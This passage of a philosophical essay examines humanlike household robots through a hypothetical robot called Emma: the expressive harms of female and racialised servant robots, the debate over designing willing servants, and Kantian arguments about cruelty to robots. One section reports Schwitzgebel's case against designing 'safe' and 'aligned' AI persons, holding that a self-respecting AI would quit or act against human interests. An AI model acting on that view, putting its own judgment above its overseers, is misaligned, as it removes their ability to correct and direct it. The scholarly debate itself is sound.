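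A better version of this answer starts from Adrienne Asch's complaint that prenatal selection lets one trait stand for the whole person. Emma's makers similarly kept a housekeeper's labor and pleasant voice but left out her opinions, tiredness, family and right to quit. The omission is insulting only if people take it to mean that what remains was all that mattered and the rest of her was just an inconvenience. Singers don't generally find recordings degrading, for example, even though a recording keeps the voice and leaves out the singer. People are more likely to see the omission as a judgment of worth when the person belongs to a group that others have long valued mainly for its service.

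That makes the narrower answer more convincing. Women, domestic workers and the descendants of enslaved people can point to a particular history and say the robot resembles it, but the executive who approved Emma's voice may see nothing in that voice about himself.

In other ways the argument is stronger against Emma than against screening. Prospective parents who decide not to select may face great expense and worry, and a law against selecting would restrict parents' control over their own lives. A company loses almost nothing by deleting a line of thanks, so even a weak moral reason could be enough to justify deleting it. The company also chose everything about Emma, whereas parents are reacting to a diagnosis they didn't choose.

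The effects also differ. Strangers seldom hear about a couple's abortion, but a company advertises its robot and puts the same voice in thousands of kitchens, so it can't claim, as a couple can, that its one decision makes no noticeable difference. Campbell and Stramondo add that it is probably worse to inflict expressive harms on a group that has already suffered much stigma, perhaps because each further slight does more damage. If so, Emma could do the most harm to the groups with the clearest complaint about it.

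### Female voices and black butlers

The best-known criticism of this kind concerns voice assistants and comes from the EQUALS Skills Coalition's *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report on women's digital skills published by UNESCO. It argued that giving assistants a female persona "often sends negative messages about girls and women", as quoted in PinkNews' *Siri and Alexa reinforce gender biases, says UN* (2019). The report's title was Siri's reply when a user called it a sexist name. Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that" by April 2019, but the report held that Siri's submissiveness when faced with such abuse hadn't changed since 2011.

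This is an expressivist argument, and the old reply is its best example. Siri could have ignored the insult, and the blush served only to make the exchange flirtatious. UNESCO's explanation is less convincing. According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, it blamed the technical teams' shortage of women. But Apple gave Siri a female default voice in the United States and a male one in the United Kingdom, as The Independent's *Apple stop using ‘female’ or ‘male’ voice by default* noted, so the makeup of the teams can't be the whole explanation. Apple may have been guessing what customers in each country expected.

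Apple has since dropped Siri's default female voice. Starting with a test release on March 31, 2021, American users had to choose among two male and two female voices when they set Siri up. The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default* asked how much this achieved, given that the sociologists Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy had objected more broadly that companies developed these assistants to do "wifework", the domestic duties that traditionally fell to wives. An assistant with a man's voice still does those duties. But Apple no longer chooses a woman's voice for its customers, so any prejudice in choosing one for the chores is now the customer's own.

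Recent research suggests that users apply ideas about women to these machines. In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine* (DeAndrea, 2026), participants rated assistants that appeared male or female and did stereotypically masculine or feminine tasks. They didn't prefer female assistants overall, but they found very feminine assistants the most credible at feminine tasks and the least credible at masculine ones. The task made no difference to the credibility of masculine assistants. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which people paid female-presenting agents less than male-presenting ones. These results don't show that a female voice expresses contempt, but they make it harder for a company to claim that the voice has nothing to do with women.

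Race has received less attention. In *What Robots Represent and Why it Matters, with Robert Sparrow*, Sparrow (2018) told a Carnegie Council audience that the racial and sexual politics of robots were in plain sight but that people seldom discussed them. His example of the two butlers assumes that a robot can seem black or white, and he cites experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues in which people attributed race to robots based on their surface color. Some designers make a robot's race explicit. The legal scholar Sinziana Gutiu pointed out that Aiko, Actroid DER and Repliee Q2, none of them built for sex, all represented young, thin, attractive Asian women. One wore a tight Hello Kitty shirt and a short denim skirt at a demonstration.

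A black robot butler in an American house would remind people of slavery, even if its owner treated it well and chose the color only because they liked it. Dark makeup on a white entertainer recalls minstrel shows in much the same way. But critics who speak of slavery, such as Cappuccio and his colleagues, are usually talking about all humanlike servants. *The Virtuous Servant Owner* discusses the work of Jordan Wales, who adds that people who feel empathy for a robot will still use it for what they bought it to do.

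The robots' makers prefer to describe them as employees. 1X, for example, promised a "personal housekeeper". One could call this a euphemism, since a housekeeper has wages and days off and the robot has neither. But it also suggests that customers want to think of themselves as employers, which we would not expect if they were drawn to the product by the chance to own somebody.

### Who decides what a robot represents

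A user might reply that Emma is just an appliance and represents nothing. Sparrow gives the most careful answer. He imagines a realistic female sex robot that can say no, struggle and cry out that the user is raping it. The robot isn't a person, so the act isn't rape, but Sparrow argues that it still represents the rape of a woman. It is hard to see why anyone would design or seek out those responses if they didn't refer to rape. Sparrow also argues that building a robot for this purpose expresses disrespect for women, whether or not it leads to real assaults.

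In Sparrow's view, the meaning of an act depends on how the community understands it, just as the meaning of a word depends on the people who speak the language. Some men may desire a robot because it is a robot and have no interest in pretending it is a woman. But as long as these men are a small minority, he thinks, sex with a woman-shaped robot will represent sex with a woman, whatever they intend.

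We could judge what the community thinks by what most people would actually conclude or by what a well-informed and scrupulous member would conclude, and the answers can differ. If a robot neither agrees to sex nor refuses it, a scrupulous observer might say that sex with it represents rape, since rape is sex without consent. Sparrow suspects that most people in Australia, North America and Britain wouldn't. He says that critics who insist the act "really" represents rape are trying to give it that meaning, not reporting one it already has.

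The same could be true of critics who call household robots slaves. Most people who watched a man ask Emma to do the dishes would probably think of a housekeeper, and there is nothing disrespectful about asking a housekeeper to do that. Unlike a housekeeper, a slave is owned and can't leave, but an onlooker can't see that in the request. An observer who knew that robots are property might see slavery after all. But she would also know that dishwashers are property, and it isn't obvious which comparison she should prefer. The insults are a clearer case, because anyone who overheard them would think they were the kind of thing people say to a woman they despise.

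Should the company then have Emma object to insults? Sparrow sees a dilemma with sex robots. If the robot can refuse, some users will enjoy overriding the refusal. If it always consents, it represents a woman who never refuses, and it does so all the time, whereas a pornographic film does so only while someone is watching. He thinks there may be no ethical way to make a sex robot modeled on a woman, and suggests making the robot look mechanical enough that sex with it represents only sex with a robot.

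The dilemma is milder for Emma than for sex robots. A robot that wept when insulted would give a bully something to enjoy, and one that said thank you would depict a woman without self-respect. But Emma can say nothing, or give a flat answer like Siri's newer one. Sex robots have no neutral option, because according to Sparrow even silence might represent a lack of consent.

Defenders of fantasy will say that representing something is not the same as endorsing it, and Sparrow has some sympathy with them, since novels would be impossible if readers had to answer for every thought they entertained. But he replies that we do condemn racist representations and have no good reason to excuse sexist ones. He also concedes that, without evidence that people who enjoy these representations go on to behave worse, the case against enjoying them has to rest on what the enjoyment shows about a person's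 character. So the appeal to meaning may not be enough by itself to condemn Emma's owner. It is a stronger objection to the company, which offers the representation to everybody.

### Changing the meaning instead of the machine

If meaning depends on the community, it can change when the community does. A generation that grows up with household robots may see Emma as just a robot. Danaher (2017) emphasizes this possibility in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*.

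Danaher begins with a scene from the television drama *Humans*. Teenage boys at a party switch off a robot that has been serving drinks and plan to have sex with it, until a girl asks whether they would knock out a real girl and do the same. The robot can't be harmed, so Danaher asks what her objection is. He finds the same two-step argument behind most criticism of sex robots. First, the robots symbolize bad sexual norms, such as the idea that women are always available. Second, making or using them will therefore have bad consequences. This differs from the expressivist argument, in which the disrespect itself is a reason against the practice.

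Danaher largely accepts the first step, but he argues that the symbolism is contingent because designers can remove it and societies can reform it. A designer could, for example, make a sex robot that looks like an ordinary woman and sometimes declines sex. To show that symbols of respect vary, he cites Herodotus's story that King Darius of Persia found that the Greeks honored their dead by burning them, the Callatians honored theirs by eating them, and each group was appalled by the other's custom. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea also ate their dead, and caught a fatal brain disease from doing so. Danaher agrees with those who say that the Fore had strong moral grounds to change what counted as respect. He concludes that the consequences of sex robots matter most, and that nobody yet knows what they are. Decades of research on pornography have produced conflicting results, and he expects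 the same of research on sex robots unless researchers collect data from the start.

The example of the Fore comes from the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who were defending markets in things like kidneys. Brennan summarized their argument in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015). Many people think that selling a kidney treats the body as a commodity. Brennan and Jaworski reply that this meaning is a social convention, and a harmful one if a market would save lives. People once thought that life insurance expressed a wish to profit from death, but they later stopped thinking so. If, by some freak of physics, an infant died whenever anyone said "Some things have a dignity, not a price!", we should stop saying it, however respectful it sounds. They conclude that when a practice is useful and otherwise harmless, we should revise the convention,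 and that individuals who ignore it in the meantime do nothing wrong.

This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to household robots as such. A woman with severe arthritis, for example, might be able to live at home only because a humanoid robot cooks and cleans for her. If her neighbors think the robot degrades humanity, it seems reasonable to ask them to reconsider, not to ask her to move into a nursing home.

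This reply is weaker as a defense of Emma's voice and thanks. Jonker, who accepts much of Brennan and Jaworski's case, admits that some meanings are very hard to change. Activists reclaimed the word "queer", but giving the swastika a new meaning might take mass amnesia. He also distinguishes markets from blackface. A market that happens to acquire an insulting meaning would still be a market without it, whereas blackface is a representation and wouldn't be blackface if it stopped representing Black people. A humanlike robot is more like blackface in this respect, since Emma's voice is meant to sound like a woman. That doesn't show that the voice represents women disrespectfully, but the company can't reasonably ask people to stop hearing a woman when it designed the voice to sound like one.

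Another objection concerns who bears the burden while the meaning changes. The company and its customers benefit from Emma at once, while women who find it demeaning have to put up with it until the old associations fade, which could take decades. Under the proposal, these women are also the ones who should adjust. Danaher's own recommendations support this complaint. He wants societies to treat sex robots as an experiment, under conditions that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel adapted from medical ethics. The risks should be fairly distributed, vulnerable people should have extra protection, and anyone affected should be able to withdraw. Danaher admits that he doesn't know how people could withdraw, since a woman who declines to lease Emma will still hear it at her neighbors' house.

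Brennan and Jaworski want us to weigh what we would lose by keeping an old meaning, and for these features that favors changing the robot. Keeping the old meaning of kidney sales may lead to deaths, whereas keeping the old meaning of a woman thanking people for insulting her only requires the company to change one line of dialogue. Changing the voice might sacrifice somewhat more, since DeAndrea's participants rated very feminine assistants higher at feminine tasks, and a neutral voice would presumably lose that advantage. But the advantage comes from the stereotype that women belong in those jobs, so the company can't reasonably cite it as a reason for women to stop minding.

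## What making a willing servant shows about its maker

Emma feels nothing, so the company that built it can reply that nobody has been mistreated. Suppose Emma were a person, with a mind and a moral status like ours, and her makers had given her a love of housework. Philosophers have debated such a servant for about two decades. Some object that making her would be bad for her, while others object to the attitude her makers would show, even if she had a happy life.

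### Petersen's defense

Steve Petersen thinks it could be permissible to make a willing servant. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) found that everyone who had considered the question called such servitude a new form of slavery. He agrees that slavery is wrong whatever the slave is made of, but he takes slavery to mean forcing people to work against their will. A robot that loved clean laundry from the start would be doing what it wanted when it washed clothes. His argument doesn't cover rewriting the desires of someone who already exists, which he considers plainly wrong.

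Petersen argues that a robot's passion for laundry, however bizarre it sounds, would be no more arbitrary than human tastes. Petersen borrows an example from Douglas Adams: we go to some trouble for the taste of dried leaves boiled in water. We didn't choose the appetites evolution gave us, and a robot might enjoy the smell of fresh sheets as much as we enjoy a good meal. The robot could also reflect on its desire and, with great effort, give it up, as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating. It would then be wrong to make the robot keep working. Nobody would own the robot. People would pay to have it made, much as they pay an obstetrician to help deliver a baby. If nudity came into fashion and the laundry ran out, Petersen thinks we would owe the robot dirty clothes to wash, even if we had no need for them.

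Petersen's later defense uses an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which makes people to order. One button produces an ordinary baby, and others produce people who love sculpture, helping others, or laundry. Most of us would hesitate over the laundry button, but Petersen can't find the point between the baby button and the laundry button at which pushing one becomes wrong. He also argues that natural selection might, in the distant future, produce humans with an overwhelming desire to help others, and we wouldn't say they lacked freedom. If the machine made an exact duplicate of one of them, it would be strange to say that only the duplicate was unfree.

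Petersen also argues that the laundry robot isn't wronged, because if its maker had pushed the sculptor button, somebody else would have existed instead. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. He accepts that a maker who can push only one button should perhaps choose the sculptor. But a maker who pushes both just adds a second contented life. If it were wrong to add lives that fall short of the best, we should also be preventing the births of animals.

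Petersen's argument is weak where it moves from "nobody is worse off" to "nobody has a complaint". *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) describes a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier. She may be no worse off, but he still shouldn't have done it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only to sell it into slavery. The child might prefer that life to never existing, but that hardly excuses the parents. Unlike the laundry robot, the child would have to work against its will, so the example doesn't refute Petersen's whole defense, but it does show that the defense can't rest on the nonidentity problem alone. Petersen admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is something "ethically fishy" about these cases.

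### The vice of manipulativeness

In 2019 the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski granted Petersen two large points. Willing servants could do more good than harm overall, and on some accounts of autonomy they could be fully autonomous. He still thought it wrong to make them, because of what it shows about their makers. His argument is roughly this:

1. People are manipulative if they are too ready to arrange things so that others will choose as they want.
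2. The makers of willing servants give them such a strong desire to serve that they could hardly choose any other life, and take no account of the servants' own ability to reason about how to live.
3. So the makers of willing servants are manipulative.
4. Manipulativeness is a vice, and it is wrong to express it in this way.

The first premise comes from Marcia Baron, who developed it from Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes. A person with the relevant virtue knows how much to steer other people, by what means and toward what ends, while a manipulative person steers them too much.

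Petersen had already dismissed objections from virtue as ad hoc. He said that calling the making of servants vicious doesn't help, since we would still want to know why it is vicious. Chomanski can answer that the makers are manipulative. We consider manipulativeness a fault in meddling relatives and scheming colleagues even when their schemes fail, so the makers can have this fault without ever manipulating anybody. The argument resembles the one against choosing an abortion from ableist motives, which also doesn't depend on harm.

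The second premise is less secure. It is unclear how strong the desire has to be. Chomanski thinks it would be manipulative to build a robot that was 80 percent likely to choose service, but he concedes that any exact threshold may be arbitrary. It is also odd to accuse someone of disregarding the reasoning of a person who doesn't exist yet. Chomanski (2023) makes a related point in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, where he imagines a professor who wants a gifted student to carry on his work. Slipping a mind-control pill into her water would be worse than giving her slanted career advice, because the pill would override values and judgment she already had. The designer of an artificial person doesn't do this, because the person has no values or judgment before being made.

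Still, the designer knows that the servant will one day be able to think about how to live, and arranges for it to reach one conclusion. That seems enough to count as steering. A man who leaves money to his unborn grandchildren on condition that they become dentists is also trying to control people who don't yet exist, though his method is much less reliable than the designer's.

### Parents and dog breeders

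This argument would be too broad if it condemned every parent who shapes a child's tastes. Parents take their children to church, teach them to like vegetables and train them for the family business. Petersen compares this with design, and thinks it is at least odd to let parents encourage a love of mathematics through upbringing but forbid them to produce it through engineering.

But the first premise condemns only people who steer others too much. Chomanski describes a couple, the McDonalds, who conceive a son, Ronald, only so that he can help on the farm. They raise him from infancy to be obedient and to enjoy the work, though they would grudgingly let him leave. Chomanski thinks they may well be acting immorally, and he judges them no better if they use genetic engineering instead. This suggests that the purpose matters more than the method. A mother who gets her son to like broccoli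 does it for his sake and leaves the rest of his life open. The McDonalds plan Ronald's whole life around their own needs, as the maker of a laundry servant does with the servant's.

The Polish philosopher Maciej Musiał thinks it matters how a desire is instilled. Parents can persuade and explain, and so respect a child's ability to reason, whereas a designer installs the desire directly. This difference is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because parents influence a baby long before she can understand reasons. Hardly anyone thinks it manipulative to sing to a baby in the hope that she will love music.

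Chomanski thinks criminal punishment would be excessive even for the McDonalds, for the same reason that a neighbor who responded by locking them in her barn would be going much too far. He concludes that the law should generally permit people to make willing servants, except perhaps extremely servile ones, even if making them is wrong.

Working dogs are a harder test, because almost nobody objects to them. Breeders produced Labradors that love to fetch, and Petersen thinks that if anything it would be unethical to stop them. He then asks us to imagine a retriever with the same desires but the intelligence of a person. Bales replies that real Labradors want many things that have nothing to do with us, and often want to keep fetching after their owners have had enough.

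Chomanski could add that an ordinary Labrador has no ideas about how to spend its life for breeders to disregard. The intelligent retriever would have such ideas. Its breeder would have steered it only a little if it merely enjoyed fetching, as some people enjoy jogging. But if the breeder had made sure it could hardly want to do anything else, we could no longer defend him by pointing to ordinary Labradors.

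### How far the criticism reaches

In 2022 Musiał accepted Chomanski's argument and extended it to almost every artificial person anyone might design. A pianist whose makers gave it an overwhelming desire to play would be in the same position as the laundry robot. Chomanski had also proposed artificial workers with more freedom, who could change jobs or stop working and would have a life outside work. The companies that hired them would pay their makers for their training. Musiał thinks these makers would still be manipulative, though less so, because their reason for giving the workers a desire to work would be to collect that money.

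Musiał even applies the criticism to a designer who ensures that an artificial person won't want to make others suffer, although he thinks manipulativeness may be justified in that case. To avoid it entirely, a designer would have to give the person no initial desires, or let an unpredictable algorithm choose them, and also make sure the person could change them later. The algorithm might choose a desire to cause suffering. Musiał wants to show what avoiding manipulativeness would require, not to recommend it.

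It seems more likely that he has stretched the idea of manipulativeness too far. On Baron's account, a virtuous person steers others by the right amount, and making sure that a new person won't enjoy torture is not steering too much. Leaving that to chance would be reckless. Danaher suggests a better alternative in *The Ethics of Designing People* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). A designer could give a person unusual intelligence, foresight and imagination but no particular job, and let the person decide what a good life would be. Such a designer chooses many traits, but it is hard to see what is manipulative about that. If that is right, Chomanski's argument counts against fewer designers than Musiał thinks, but it still counts against those who make willing servants.

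### Slavery, inequality, autonomy and self-respect

Other critics focus more on the servant's interests. In 2006, Mark Walker imagined the Mary Poppins 3000, a robot nanny that hurries from the assembly line to your house and begs to look after your children. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Walker called it a "happy slave" because its makers had robbed it of the ability to choose and carry out its own plan of life. Petersen answers that the nanny could reflect on its desires as well as we can on ours, and that we didn't choose our strongest desires either. But nobody gave us our desires to make us serve them, as the makers did with the nanny.

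Musiał's earlier objection, from 2017, concerns unequal relationships, and he adapted it from Jürgen Habermas's criticism of genetic enhancement. A short man can attribute his height to luck, but someone whose parents chose his height knows that he is living up to their expectations. A servant likewise knows that it exists to serve its designer's purposes, and it may feel inferior to people whom nobody designed, or they may treat it as inferior. This objection, too, mainly concerns the servant's interests. In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher doubts that a desire is more one's own because it arose by chance, and adds that the servant might be able to have itself reprogrammed. But he concedes that a person might be disturbed to learn that somebody had designed them to do the ironing.

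Bales argues that willing servitude impairs autonomy, which he regards as one of the central goods of a life. A servant whose basic desire is to serve has no independent desires, since it wants to vacuum only because somebody else wants a clean floor. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. This argument is weaker for Petersen's laundry robot, which loves laundry for its own sake. Bales's conclusion is about the servant's interests, but his reasoning also involves the maker's attitude, because he thinks it is illegitimate to shape people's desires in a way that shows a lack of respect for their agency.

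In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects to making AI persons that never act against human interests ("safe") and whose goals match ours ("aligned"). His example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make a girl's life modestly better. Klara is happy, but she can't value herself as anyone's equal. Schwitzgebel contrasts her with Cam, a real custodian who has contentedly cleaned up a university cafeteria since the 1980s. A self-respecting robot could choose Cam's life, but it would quit if conditions became bad enough, so it would be neither safe nor aligned. This objection concerns what the servant is owed, not the maker's attitude. A well-meaning engineer who made Klara obedient out of fear of dangerous AI would still have made a person without self-respect.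 Schwitzgebel takes that danger seriously, and would allow an exception if humanity's survival depended on it.

### Attitudes toward humans, and a machine that only resembles one

Someone can have a low opinion of artificial persons without having a low opinion of humans, but human worth is supposed not to depend on usefulness. If artificial persons have whatever gives humans their worth, a maker who creates one just to do the laundry either doesn't believe that this feature gives anyone such worth or makes an exception when it is convenient. Humans have reason to worry about both attitudes. Slaveholders, for example, believed in the dignity of some people but made an exception for those they enslaved. Schwitzgebel compares a world of happy artificial servants to one with a master race and a race of slaves, and thinks anyone with egalitarian views should find it revolting.

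Chomanski adds that people who get used to deciding what robots will want may become more willing to manipulate other humans in the same way. Petersen is more hopeful, arguing that we don't assume everybody likes haggis because some people do, and that children who met persons with unfamiliar passions might learn to respect a wider range of lives. But he had earlier conceded that servants who looked like us could lead us to expect servility from other humans, and that a robot shaped like a laundry bin would be less likely to. These are predictions about behavior, so they need evidence.

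Most of these objections don't apply to Emma as first described, a machine with no inner life. Chomanski thinks today's Siri and Alexa are surely not harmed when people treat them as obedient servants. Schwitzgebel has no objection to a safe and aligned machine if its makers know that it lacks humanlike moral status. The charge of manipulativeness also fails, because Emma makes no choices of its own that a programmer could manipulate.

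However, a maker's attitude depends on what he believes about the machine, and he can be wrong. Suppose an engineer were convinced that a chatbot was a person, as Blake Lemoine was about LaMDA, and then trained it to have a strong desire to obey. He would show the vice even if the chatbot felt nothing, just as a man who shoots a mannequin he mistakes for his neighbor shows that he is willing to kill. A company that had good reason to suspect its robot was a person, and preferred not to find out, would be almost as bad.

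If the company knows that Emma has no mind, a critic has to object to its resemblance to a willing servant. Suppose Emma tells the family that nothing makes it happier than cleaning up after them. No one has manipulated a person into wanting this, but the company is selling a pretend version of Petersen's willing servant. Some customers might enjoy the pretense but be horrified by the real thing, just as readers of murder mysteries would be horrified by a real murder. So the line doesn't prove that its writers are manipulative. But women can still object to it, as they can to Emma's thanks for insults, because it depicts a woman with no wishes of her own.

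## Whether cruelty or kindness to a machine shows character

So far the criticism has fallen mainly on Emma's makers, but the family deals with the robot every day. The teenager who calls it a stupid cow might be nasty, or might be becoming nasty. He can't wrong Emma, because it feels nothing. People who still blame him usually borrow Kant's argument about dogs.

### Kant's old dog

Kant thought that people have duties only to beings capable of reason and morality, and that they therefore cannot owe a dog anything. But in his lectures on ethics he condemned a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to earn its keep. Kant said the man damages his own kindness and humanity, which he needs in dealing with people. He called our duties concerning animals indirect, meaning that we owe them to ourselves or to other people.

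In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant also argued that wantonly destroying beautiful things in nature, even lifeless ones, violates a duty to oneself because it weakens a feeling that prepares people for morality. He considered cruelty to animals much worse because it dulls the sympathy that people need for one another. *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, which quotes these passages, places social robots nearer to animals than to lifeless things because people attribute thoughts and feelings to the robots.

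Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at MIT, is the best known of many writers who apply Kant's argument to robots. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, puts their version roughly like this:

1. People who regularly mistreat robots that look and act as if they could feel become more likely to mistreat other people.
2. We shouldn't do anything that makes us more likely to mistreat other people.
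3. So we ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

The robot only has to resemble something that feels, whether or not it feels anything itself. The argument therefore applies to Emma but not to a dishwasher.

### Revealing a vice and producing one

The first premise is a prediction, but people who find robot abuse disturbing often think something must already be wrong with anyone who enjoys it. Darling conflates the two ideas in a passage that Flattery quotes. She writes that "our actions towards non-humans reflect our morality", and then that if we treat animals inhumanely "we become inhumane persons".

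English translations of Kant differ in the same way, over whether cruelty to animals makes a man hard or shows that he is hard already. In one, a man who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". In another, he "is also no less hardened towards men", and Kant adds that we can know the human heart even from how it deals with animals.

The claim that an act reveals bad character doesn't imply that the act makes character worse, or vice versa. Suppose a man keeps a diary in which he gloats over his neighbors' misfortunes. The diary reveals malice, even if he is polite to them all his life and writing it never makes him worse. A gentle man who works in a slaughterhouse because he can't find another job reveals no cruelty, but the job might make him callous.

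To show that abusing robots produces a vice, researchers would have to find out how people behave afterward, and so far they have little evidence either way. The claim that the abuse reveals a vice depends on the person's state of mind at the time rather than on later behavior, but state of mind can also be hard to determine.

### Sparrow's asymmetry

Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot reveals a person's character. He avoids arguing that it makes people crueler, because that case would depend on disputed research into violent games and pornography, and he thinks it would persuade only those who already agree. He relies instead on virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that asks what sort of person someone is before asking what they should do. In this tradition, virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic feelings and fantasies, so a person who enjoys "torturing" a robot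 is already cruel, because such enjoyment is part of cruelty.

In one of his examples, a man beats a lifelike robot dog that can flinch, cower and cry out. The man works himself into a rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. It is hard not to think badly of the man, even if he owned the robot and bought it for this purpose.

Sparrow feels no inclination to praise an owner who remembers to pat her robot dog every day, takes it for walks, gives it treats and speaks to it kindly. His asymmetry claim is that people can show real vices, but not real virtues, in how they treat robots.

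Sparrow offers two explanations. One is that we are generally more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice, because there are more ways to be bad than good and because overlooking a vice does more damage. We judge attempted murder almost as harshly as murder, even when the attempt was hopelessly incompetent, but an equally incompetent attempt to help makes us wonder whether the person wanted to help. He admits that this explains why kindness to a robot might earn little credit, but not why it should earn none.

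The other explanation is that virtue requires *practical wisdom*, Aristotle's term for understanding what a good life is and how to act well in a particular situation. This includes knowing how the world works. Kindness aims at the welfare of people or animals, and anyone with practical wisdom knows that a robot has no welfare, so being nice to a robot doesn't count as kindness. Vice doesn't require such wisdom, so a person can still be cruel to a robot.

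Sparrow allows some exceptions. A person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be acting out of concern for real dogs, which can be virtuous. Someone who reasonably mistook the robot for a real dog might also be showing kindness. But Sparrow finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real ones.

He seems right that the owner who pats her robot isn't doing it any good. If she knows what it is, she is playing. The man with the baseball bat also knows his target is a robot, but that doesn't turn his cruelty into play. This must be because kindness tries to benefit someone, while cruelty can consist in enjoying suffering. The owner benefits no one, but the man can enjoy the appearance of suffering even where there is none.

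By the same reasoning, an owner who is delighted when her robot dog wags its tail enjoys the appearance of happiness, and that suggests something good about her. Sparrow partly concedes this when he calls kindness to a robot "some evidence of a kind disposition". Parents choosing between two babysitters would learn something from watching either of them with a robot dog. So the asymmetry is more plausible as a claim about acts than about what they reveal, since patting the robot may be a sign of a kind person even though it isn't a kind act.

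The claim also doesn't hold for every virtue. Suppose Emma drops a tray of glasses and the father, though tired, keeps his temper. He shows real patience, even though Emma wouldn't have minded if he had shouted. But some vices need a victim. Parents who forget to feed a child are neglectful, but nobody can neglect Emma by forgetting to charge it. The difference seems to depend on whether a trait essentially concerns someone else's welfare, as kindness and neglect do, or can consist entirely in how a person feels and controls himself.

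### Coeckelbergh's replies

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, answers that we should treat virtue and vice alike. People may be quicker to condemn cruelty to robots than to praise kindness, but that doesn't show they judge well, and he says perhaps they ought to praise kindness more.

Coeckelbergh also argues that vice requires knowledge. A vicious person has to know how to do harm and do it deliberately, so if ignorance prevents virtue, it should prevent vice too. It seems doubtful that vice requires this knowledge. A man who sticks pins in a doll hoping to kill his neighbor is malicious, however little he knows about what kills people. But a woman who hides a lucky charm in her neighbor's house to protect her from illness is just as mistaken, and she seems kind. So Coeckelbergh is right that false beliefs don't separate virtue from vice. Hiding the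 charm differs from giving treats to a robot dog because the neighbor, unlike the robot, can fall ill. Sparrow's argument therefore depends less on practical wisdom in general than on the need for a real recipient.

Coeckelbergh sees a problem with the idea that kindness needs a recipient with real needs. Virtue ethics appealed to writers on robots because it let them condemn abuse without first settling what robots are, but this idea would force them to ask about the robot's properties. He also asks who gets to decide which needs are real. White men long denied or misdescribed the needs of women and non-white people, and robot companies that sell "companions" and "friends" want customers to see their products in a certain way.

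Sparrow can accept the first point. He can condemn the man with the baseball bat without a theory of robot minds, and the ordinary view of robots is enough reason to withhold praise from the owner with the treats. The point about history has more force against anyone who is too sure of the ordinary view. A user who couldn't tell whether a chatbot suffered, and was gentle with it for that reason, would be showing real consideration. That doesn't help Emma's family, who know that the machine can't suffer.

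A more persuasive reply concerns training. Coeckelbergh suggests that someone could practice kindness on a robot in order to be kind to people later, much as pilots learn to fly in simulators. This requires no illusion, since the trainee knows she is practicing. But Sparrow never denied that a person could become kind this way, only that the practice is itself kindness. Similarly, a trainee who lands smoothly in a simulator may have become a better pilot, but she has not landed a plane with passengers. The comparison therefore supports a claim about what kindness to robots might produce, which needs evidence of later behavior just as the claim about cruelty does.

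Coeckelbergh has also argued that virtue ethicists concentrate too much on individuals. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that people acquire virtues through a *practice*, a shared activity with a history and its own standards of excellence. He also uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that society shapes people's habits, including how they move, without their noticing. A child who kicks a robot may have learned to kick at home, at school or at a football club. Men who vandalize a sex robot are acting within a long history of how men have treated women. Coeckelbergh still holds such people responsible, but he thinks the practice is also at fault and that they will find it hard to change without support from those around them.

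This makes it harder to judge character from conduct. If Emma's whole family insults the machine and laughs at its thanks, the teenager may just be joining in. His insults would then reveal more about the household, and less about him than if he had started the habit. The company would share the blame, because it wrote the line that everyone laughs at.

### Recognition before reflection

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue in *Sympathy for Dolores* that living with a robot might corrupt even someone who knows it is a machine. In their view, people respond to a social robot's face, voice and gestures as they would to a person's, before they reflect on what it is. People respond to one another out of the same habits.

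A humanlike robot seems to respond to its user, which matters because, according to social recognition theory, people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others treat them. A robot that obeys every order and never objects treats its user as a master. People in authority are usually expected to be competent and accountable, but a robot's owner gets deference without having to be either. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that owners will start to feel entitled to deference and lose some of their empathy for others.

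They even suggest that robot servants could corrupt their masters more than human slaves did, since a slave should at least make the master feel questioned. That seems too generous to slaveholders, many of whom apparently didn't feel questioned. But Emma does fit the description in one respect, because she responds to insults with thanks, while a human housekeeper might give the person a look or resign.

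Cappuccio and colleagues argue that moral character consists largely of habits that people can't directly control. It takes very little practical wisdom to tell Emma from a person, but knowing that Emma is a machine may not change a user's habit of ordering it about. They also don't recommend training oneself to feel nothing for robots, because people use the same capacity for empathy with one another.

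For this reason they value affection for a robot more than Sparrow does. They describe a child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain the family's robot dog. They don't think the parents should dismiss the child's grief just because the dog was a machine. The parents might hold a funeral, and the child could learn something about loss, as with a living pet.

The argument differs from Sparrow's because it doesn't require anyone to enjoy cruelty. A polite family could be spoiled by getting used to obedience. Cappuccio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence for this prediction and that long-term studies are lacking. Habits can also be quite specific. People who order their dogs to sit don't usually take that tone with guests.

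### An actor, a gamer, an engineer and a user who knows

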